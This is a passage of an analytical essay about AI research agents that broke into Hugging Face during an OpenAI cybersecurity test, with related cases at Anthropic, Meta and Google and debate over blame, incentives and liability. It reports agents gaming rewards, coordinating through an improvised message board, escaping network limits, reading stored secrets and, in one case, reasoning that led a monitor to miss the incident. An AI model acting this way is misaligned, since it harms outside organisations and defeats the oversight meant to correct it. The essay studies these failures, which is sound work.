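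All this could have happened at a company with no competitors. A public laboratory that wanted an AI system to work for days on a hard scientific problem would also value persistence, and could miss a flaw in one of its training exercises. Commercial pressure may have left OpenAI less time to find such flaws, but the training records alone can't show that.

### The safeguards and the warnings

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that protect its products. It had a good reason to leave out some of them, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent the company from measuring how well a model can hack. OpenAI needs that measurement to decide what safeguards the model requires.

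That reason does not apply to monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI already had programs that checked agents' written reasoning for dangerous behaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It later found that the research agents' tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software.

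These are OpenAI's own results, and the company had improved its monitors by studying the incident they were meant to catch. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked an outside system, about six still would.

OpenAI's staff also had several chances to notice the problem for themselves.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
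|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled July's first security incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service, which then failed | Staff repaired and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
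| 19 July | A new alert about agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not know about it for a week. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. By the time OpenAI acted, its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

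OpenAI's technical report says that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account says they "should have". The second wording is fairer. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were communicating through a system meant for something else and using it to move around the network. That was enough to show that the test was out of control, whether or not they could foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

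### Whether this was an ordinary organisational failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce disasters however hard people try to run them well. These systems have many parts that can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and are so *tightly coupled* that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's main example was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined and misled the operators. By "normal" he meant that accidents come from the system's design, not that they happen often.

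Much of the intrusion fits this description. Each element is harmless by itself: a task with no solution, a persistent model, a service that many agents share, and a paper that describes a stricter scorer than the one in use. OpenAI calls their combination "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Perrow would answer that each particular combination is rare, but a complex system has so many possible combinations that one will eventually occur.

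The attack was also fast. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. But the weeks before it fit Perrow's theory much less well. OpenAI had more than six weeks to act between the first sighting in late May and the breach, including two weeks after the alert of 27 June, so the disaster was not inevitable in Perrow's sense.

Diane Vaughan's work explains those weeks better. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle had come back safely and the engineers had found reasons to accept the damage. They accepted a little more with each flight. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

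OpenAI shows signs of it. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an employee says that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. Staff followed that pattern in early July, when they fixed the faults they had found and then restarted the tests. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that those plants and large technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe.

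However, normalisation requires people to know about a problem and get used to it. The team that saw the message board in May apparently did not make its importance clear to the leaders who dealt with the failure in July, which looks more like poor communication. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June may have seen similar behaviour before and stopped worrying about it, but they may also have thought the agents were safely contained, or doubted that they had the authority to stop an experiment. OpenAI has not said which. It now expects responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

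OpenAI's handling of the warnings was therefore fairly typical of what happens before many industrial accidents. The source of the danger was more unusual, because within about a day of the restart on 7 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet. Unlike a damaged seal on the shuttle, AI agents can look for a way around a repair, so a habit of patching problems and carrying on is riskier with them than it was with the shuttle.

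### Whether haste was to blame

Vaughan's study is also a warning against assuming that greed explains a failure like this. She rejected the popular story that NASA's managers knowingly risked lives to stay on schedule. In her account, the pressure to keep launching had shaped what everyone considered normal, so people could follow the usual procedures and still make a terrible decision.

No published evidence shows that commercial haste caused OpenAI's omissions. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators point to a deadline, a competitor's release or a manager's order that led anyone to leave the test unmonitored or let it continue. The research model was not a product. OpenAI restarted its tests very soon after rebuilding the damaged service. That could be a sign of hurry, but staff who believed they had fixed the problem would have done the same.

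The outside investigation could not settle this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, and how OpenAI responded to the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They took no payment, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

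According to The Decoder, METR recommends *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Such a test could show whether the rewarded cheats led to the attack. To learn whether competition led to the omissions, an investigator would need schedules, staff messages and the reasons people gave at the time for leaving the monitors off. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its processes had shaped its response.

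### The same trouble at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it announced, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth case. The testing company Irregular had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open, so it did not have to break out of the test environment.

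Anthropic at first judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had reasonably believed that the outside world was part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that Claude had ignored or misread strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst, uploading malicious software to a public site. When researchers replayed that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

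OpenAI's view shifted in the same direction. In a September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and later as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Neither company dropped the organisational explanation, but closer study gave both more reason to worry about the models.

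On 5 August, one day after launching its first coding agent, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the test's open internet connection to a mistake by Irregular, which also built Anthropic's tests. There were also three cases at Google, but its model ended each intrusion once it identified the target as a real company. Willison (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that Google knew about these cases in July and did not disclose them until the newspaper asked.

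These cases make it harder to blame the Hugging Face intrusion on one unusually careless company or one unusually bad model. But Anthropic's and Meta's tests went wrong through the same supplier, Irregular, so the open connections are stronger evidence about Irregular than about the industry. None of the other companies reported hundreds of agents working together, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide what it did.

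Such events may be both rare and predictable. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 similar runs would produce about four harmful ones. The real rate could easily be different, since four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and the search missed some transcripts. But companies run these tests many thousands of times, so even a very small risk per run will probably lead to an incident.

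The recurrence does not favour either account, because these companies use similar training methods and also compete with one another. The most useful exception is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. This shows that such actions can occur when the tester is under no commercial pressure, although the company that trained the model was under that pressure.

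Anthropic provides the best evidence that speed contributed to incidents at an AI company. By spring 2026 it was making new training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to its own incidents. Anthropic does not attribute the earlier pace to competition, but a company in a race would have an obvious motive to work that fast.

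### The two questions applied to the intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have happened with a better-aligned model, even if the incentives had been the same. A model that respected the limits of its task would have reported that the exercise was impossible. This standard is realistic, because some copies of the same model refused to join the attack. Better training also seems to help. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

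However, the model would have to be extremely reliable. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70%, and Vaid's experiments suggest that others might then copy it.

The intrusion could still have happened with the same technology and no commercial pressure. A public laboratory might have rewarded the same cheats by accident, and it would have had the same reason to test the model with its filters off. It might have had more time to remove the impossible tasks and set up monitoring, but it might also have become used to small escapes, as NASA became used to damaged seals. Nobody knows how it would have responded to the alert of 27 June.

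If OpenAI had stopped the test that day and kept it stopped until it understood what the agents were doing, Hugging Face would probably have been safe, even with the same model and competitors. Poor oversight was therefore as much a cause of the intrusion as the model's behaviour. Better oversight would not catch everything. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

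For the industry-incentive account to hold, competition must also have caused the poor oversight or the flawed rewards. That is plausible, given what Anthropic has said about its own pace, but for OpenAI it remains an inference. OpenAI paused training afterwards, which shows that it could slow down once the danger was public, but not why it carried on in June. The evidence that the agents knowingly exceeded their task is much more direct, because they wrote it down.

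## Whether the fear of a rogue AI is a product of the industry

Some critics of AI companies think the fear of rogue machines comes from the industry. Their essays often combine three claims: that technologists expect AI to behave as their own companies do, that companies spread the fear to sell products or shape the law, and that the fear draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a sincere warning can still distract from present harm, and a company can profit from a correct warning.

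### Machines that behave like companies

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang began *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI system built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists found this believable because they had themselves built organisations that pursued one goal and ignored the damage. He thought the end of the world that Silicon Valley imagined was brought about by capitalism disguised as a machine.

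The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance proves very little. Fusion power plants would resemble stars for good physical reasons, but it would be silly to conclude that stars are the real fusion power plants and that nobody will ever build one.

Projection also poorly explains where the idea came from. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay very critical of the whole subject, traces the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good in the 1950s and 1960s. They had no technology companies to project onto machines. The dangerous machine Minsky described was trying to prove a theorem, which is not a commercial goal.

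Chiang has since made a different argument, about the machines rather than the people who fear them. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's doubts about an *intelligence explosion*, in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end. If Chiang is right, one route to a rogue superintelligence is closed, whatever technologists feel about capitalism. AI has begun to speed up AI research since then, as METR found at Anthropic, but that does not show that the process would continue without limit.

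Other writers, including the novelist Charles Stross, have described corporations as slow AIs, and the comparison holds beyond the similarities Grace pointed out. Money and political influence help with almost any business plan, so soap makers and missile makers both seek them. Companies also fight attempts to break them up, much as people who fear a rogue AI expect it to resist being switched off.

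But a company needs people to carry out its plans, and they can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them alerted a person. Governments can also regulate a company because it has an address, a bank account and directors who could go to prison. They can regulate an AI system through its owner, but no owner would control a system that had copied itself onto stolen computers.

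Companies also act at human speed. A regulator that takes a month to respond can stop a company's year-long plan, but not a plan that a group of agents carries out in a day. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack joined within hours.

All three differences make an AI system harder to control than a company, so the analogy is a weak reason to dismiss the fear of rogue AI. If anything, it supports that fear. It also supports the industry-incentive account, because organisations that already pursue narrow goals decide what AI systems learn to do.

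### Whether companies profit from the fear

Accusations of deliberate scaremongering became common in autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Marx had argued that stories about the end of humanity impress investors. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have, over time, cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people can't understand. He thinks this leads journalists to accept the companies' warnings without asking where they come from. His charge is different from lying, because he adds that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves.

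In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), Atal Ahmadzai alleges that it is. He compares talk of AI "going rogue" to the legal fiction that a corporation is a person, and thinks both shield businesses from accountability. He accuses AI laboratories of presenting the Hugging Face intrusion as the work of an autonomous agent instead of explaining human failures such as flawed protocols and unchecked competition. The accusation is only partly fair, because OpenAI's August report did describe tests without monitoring, rewards for cheating and missed warnings, though it did not blame competition for them.

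O'Sullivan makes the most detailed case. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology make themselves look like its only responsible guardians. Ordinary questions about profit then seem less relevant, which helps to justify enormous valuations. He also notes that people have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. A date like that is close enough to attract investment but far enough away to postpone accountability.

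His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees whom OpenAI had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and Altman soon returned. This is good evidence that a company's investors and staff can defeat a board that tries to restrain its chief executive, as the industry-incentive account would predict, but much weaker evidence that anybody invented the danger of a rogue AI.

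The critics disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the fear helps them keep regulation to a minimum, while Ahmadzai thinks they are inviting regulation that protects their own power. A company could want strict rules in one area and none in another. But if critics treat both support for regulation and opposition to it as signs of the same plot, it is hard to see what would prove them wrong.

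The worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests, is reasonable. Suppose the law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The effect depends on how the rules are written, though. O'Sullivan points out that the main US executive order on AI, number 14110, put its strongest obligations on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A threshold like that would exempt most start-ups.

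In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. This request would be awkward for their employers. The employees wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so they feared losing control of AI partly because of the industry's incentives. The view that these incentives are the main danger is compatible with the fear of rogue AI being justified, and some versions of it depend on that.

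Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the company leaders who warn about rogue AI held the same views long before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, in a recorded debate with Yudkowsky and others, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped different organisations could cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

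These dates rule out that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. Investors, recruits and journalists may still have preferred founders who already believed in the danger, in which case the fear could help a company grow without anyone lying.

Alexander also thinks that scaring the public would be an "incredibly dumb" strategy, and public opinion gives him some support. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown and complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. But companies sometimes choose bad strategies, so this is weaker evidence than Amodei's record.

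A slowdown could still be profitable if every company had to take part, as it is in Gan's model. But the prospect of profit doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### What researchers outside the companies think

If the fear were mainly a sales technique, researchers with nothing to sell should be much less worried. Alexander's main evidence that it isn't one is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, who he says were mostly academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals.

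Alexander's first figure is slightly higher than the previous survey's results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that news reports on the same survey gave a less alarming figure, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

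These figures are compatible because the 5% was the middle answer. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, the middle answer is 5%, but two of the five, or 40%, say at least 10%. Alexander chose the more striking way to present such results. His figure also covers a permanent loss of power that people might survive, so it is not a figure for extinction alone.

A survey can mislead if worried people are more likely to answer it. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes some kinds of bias less likely, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. Skill at building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects over decades, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how large the danger is. Katja Grace, who says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times,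 doubts that anyone can be confident of catastrophe.

Later evidence also shows concern well beyond the companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

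Alexander overstates Geoffrey Hinton's independence from the industry. He says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on AI, was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander also mentions. Hinton is believable because he resigned to speak more freely about the danger, but he was still part of the industry.

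Researchers outside the companies can have financial interests too. O'Sullivan notes that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, have put a lot of money into AI safety research, and that young researchers go where the funding is. This may help explain why the field of AI safety grew, but it is a less convincing explanation for the views of 1,580 people who publish on AI in general.

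Expert concern is not focused on rogue machines, either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was not an evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the biggest mistake was to rule out catastrophe.

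### Whether the fear hides present harm

O'Sullivan's essay lists harms that he thinks talk of superintelligence draws attention away from. Software sets the pace of warehouse workers and tracks their breaks. People in poorer countries look at images of abuse all day to train filters. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. None of this requires a superintelligence, and O'Sullivan argues that governments could act on all of it now.

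A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature made a similar complaint and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it does not help us decide what to do if attention is scarce and one danger crowds out another.

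In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how serious various dangers were.

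The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right, the same items should also have lowered concern about present harms. The table shows how that concern changed compared with the control group.

| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Change | Clear after correction for many tests? |
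|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3,000 people) | Whether AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 (3,000 people) | How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| 2 | How much they would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| 3 (4,800 people) | Whether AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | Whether AI can cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| 3 | How much they would matter | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

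The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

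Reading about extinction for a few minutes does not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. The experiments did not test the effect of years of such coverage, and they measured what people said, not what they did. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. If that is right, a company that wanted to frighten the public would do better to talk about unemployment. Some of these researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work.

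Distraction could also happen in governments, universities and charities, where money and staff time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from distraction in individual readers and concludes that the results from readers do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. A ministry with ten AI specialists that assigns eight to superintelligence has only two left for biased hiring software, even if its staff care about both problems.

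O'Sullivan's evidence is that governments have built institutions for extreme risks, such as Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, while protection for workers has lagged behind. This doesn't show that the effort would otherwise have gone to workers. Governments neglected many of workers' problems before anyone in politics talked about superintelligence. He also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act covers present harms as well as the risks of the most powerful models, so a legislature can work on both.

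*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction increased the hype and investment around AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry more. It also questions whether OpenAI encouraged talk of extinction to hide smaller problems, since the company's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind. But it accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms.

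### When a speaker's motive matters

A company's motive for making a claim about AI can't make the claim false. If a company that sells smoke alarms warns that a building is on fire, the residents should still look for smoke. The motive matters when the company's word is the only evidence people have, as it often is with unreleased models.

A self-interested warning about an AI model may deserve no weight, but it is not a reason to think the model is safer than before. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An expert who has seen the model would warn people 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. A warning from this expert raises the chance of danger to 50%. If the expert owned shares that go up after a warning, and would give one 60% of the time even if the model were safe, the warning would raise the chance only to about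 14%. If the expert were equally likely to warn in either case, the chance would stay at 10%.

A warning about AI is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to Alexander, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not show that his view was typical. The most worried employees are the most likely to resign, and colleagues who saw the same models and were not alarmed had no reason to speak publicly.

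Critics of the industry have interests too. Writers known for criticising technology companies would lose some of their audience if they decided the companies were right. This interest is much smaller than a stake in an AI company. It matters little when others can check the facts, such as the conditions in a warehouse, but it matters more when a critic says what executives secretly want, since readers can't check that.

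People should be most skeptical of companies that say AI poses no danger. Reassurance helps sell a product and keeps regulators away, so a company has a reason to offer it whether or not it is true. Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun may still be right, but his confidence alone should be no more persuasive than Amodei's alarm, and both men's arguments need the same examination.

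## Who is responsible when an AI system does harm

No OpenAI employee told the agents to break into Hugging Face, but many contributed by building flawed training exercises, running the test without monitors or letting it continue after an alert. Philosophers describe two difficulties in assigning blame in such cases. A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine does harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contributed to a harm that none seems to have done enough to deserve the blame.

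### Harm without a culprit

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know roughly what it would do and had control over it. A manufacturer who writes every rule a machine follows usually meets both conditions. When a machine learns from experience, neither the manufacturer nor the owner can predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility would not cover some of the harm they did.

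The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software faults, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early complaints all contributed, so nobody could trace the injuries to one person's mistake. Nissenbaum also warned that people use computers as scapegoats, and that software companies insisted on owning their programs while refusing to take responsibility for them.

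When many people contributed to an AI system that does harm, good records can help establish who is responsible by showing who decided what, but they don't help if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Critics of Matthias reply that people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee exactly what would go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame the driver for deciding to drink and drive. By the same reasoning, a developer that runs a model it can't predict is responsible for the decision to run it. This argument works only if the developer had some reason to expect harm of roughly that kind. Someone who built a learning toy in 2004 might have had no such reason, but OpenAI's staff knew by 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board to move around the company's network.

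Another answer is to blame the organisation. A company has procedures for making decisions, can change them and can pay for the damage, so we can hold it responsible without finding a guilty employee. But shareholders may then pay for a choice that an executive made and profited from.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "responsibility" can mean deserving blame, having to explain what happened, having to answer to the public or having to prevent future harm. A legislature can impose the last three on a company even when nobody deserves blame.

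Matthias's gap is hardest to close in criminal law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called the Hugging Face intrusion a "crime", Booth reports. But the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. If an employee had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have had a suspect. Civil law, which deals mainly with compensation, doesn't usually require intent.

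### Two excuses

Developers can use either the rogue-AI account or the industry-incentive account to excuse themselves. If a system chose its own aims and hid them, its makers can blame the machine and present themselves as victims too. If the industry's incentives caused the harm, each company can say that the market forced it and that stopping alone would have changed nothing, which is the problem of many hands on the scale of an industry.

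Neither account has to weaken blame. Suppose a company's managers believe the rogue-AI account and think a model they are building has a 10% chance of escaping their control. If they build it and it escapes, they can't claim to be surprised. Their decision is worse than if they had thought the model harmless. After a disaster, Hubinger's public estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone would make Anthropic harder to defend in court.

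The market excuse has some truth in it, because in the race model where every firm suffers from a disaster, a firm that drops out can expect to do worse than one that stays in. But a getaway driver is still to blame even if the robbers would have found another driver. The threat of losing customers also falls short of duress, which in English and American criminal law generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

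Competitive pressure can still reduce how much blame someone deserves. We judge a hungry thief less harshly than a rich one, and a company that would go bankrupt if it waited is in a harder position than one with a comfortable lead. People who could have relieved the pressure, such as legislators who knew about the race and made no rules for it, also share the blame. But the company is still partly responsible, especially since OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company in the race can sometimes hold back a model.

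### How the law treats "the machine did it"

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website gave the correct rule, which was that the airline did not pay such refunds after the flight. When Moffatt sought the money, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

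In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about refunds. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, because the tribunal handles small claims, and a chatbot that misstates a refund policy is very different from an agent that finds a new way onto the internet.

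Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the agents had acted alone. It could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but the warnings its staff received in May and June would make that difficult.

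AB 316 closes only part of the responsibility gap, because Matthias's argument was more about prediction than autonomy. A defendant in California can still argue that nobody could have predicted what a model did.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person therefore has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the victim has shown that it is likely. Courts can also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

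The directive still lets a maker escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might cover the case described in the rogue-AI account, in which a system has a hidden aim that no existing test can reveal. Individual countries can restrict the defence, so liability may differ across Europe.

Hugging Face could not bring a claim under the directive even if the intrusion happened again in 2027. Only natural persons can do so, not companies, and the model that did most of the damage was never on the market.

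### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him into a "dark and hopeless place", whereas a trusted person might have urged him to get help. He had been using ChatGPT for homework, and the Daily Journal reports that the conversations about suicide developed over the last seven months of his life.

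In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, Adam's parents argue that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed. They also say OpenAI had the means to step in. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

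The claim about haste is close to the industry-incentive account. The parents allege that OpenAI brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of an announcement by Google, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. In October 2025 they added that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on suicide before Adam died, replacing an instruction that ChatGPT refuse such conversations with one that it continue them. The parents must still prove these allegations in court.

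The *First Amended Complaint* shows how lawyers deal with a harm that many people may have contributed to. It names several OpenAI companies and Altman personally as defendants, along with ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors. The parents can add their names later if internal documents show who made the important decisions.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described already having suicidal thoughts in the several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards.

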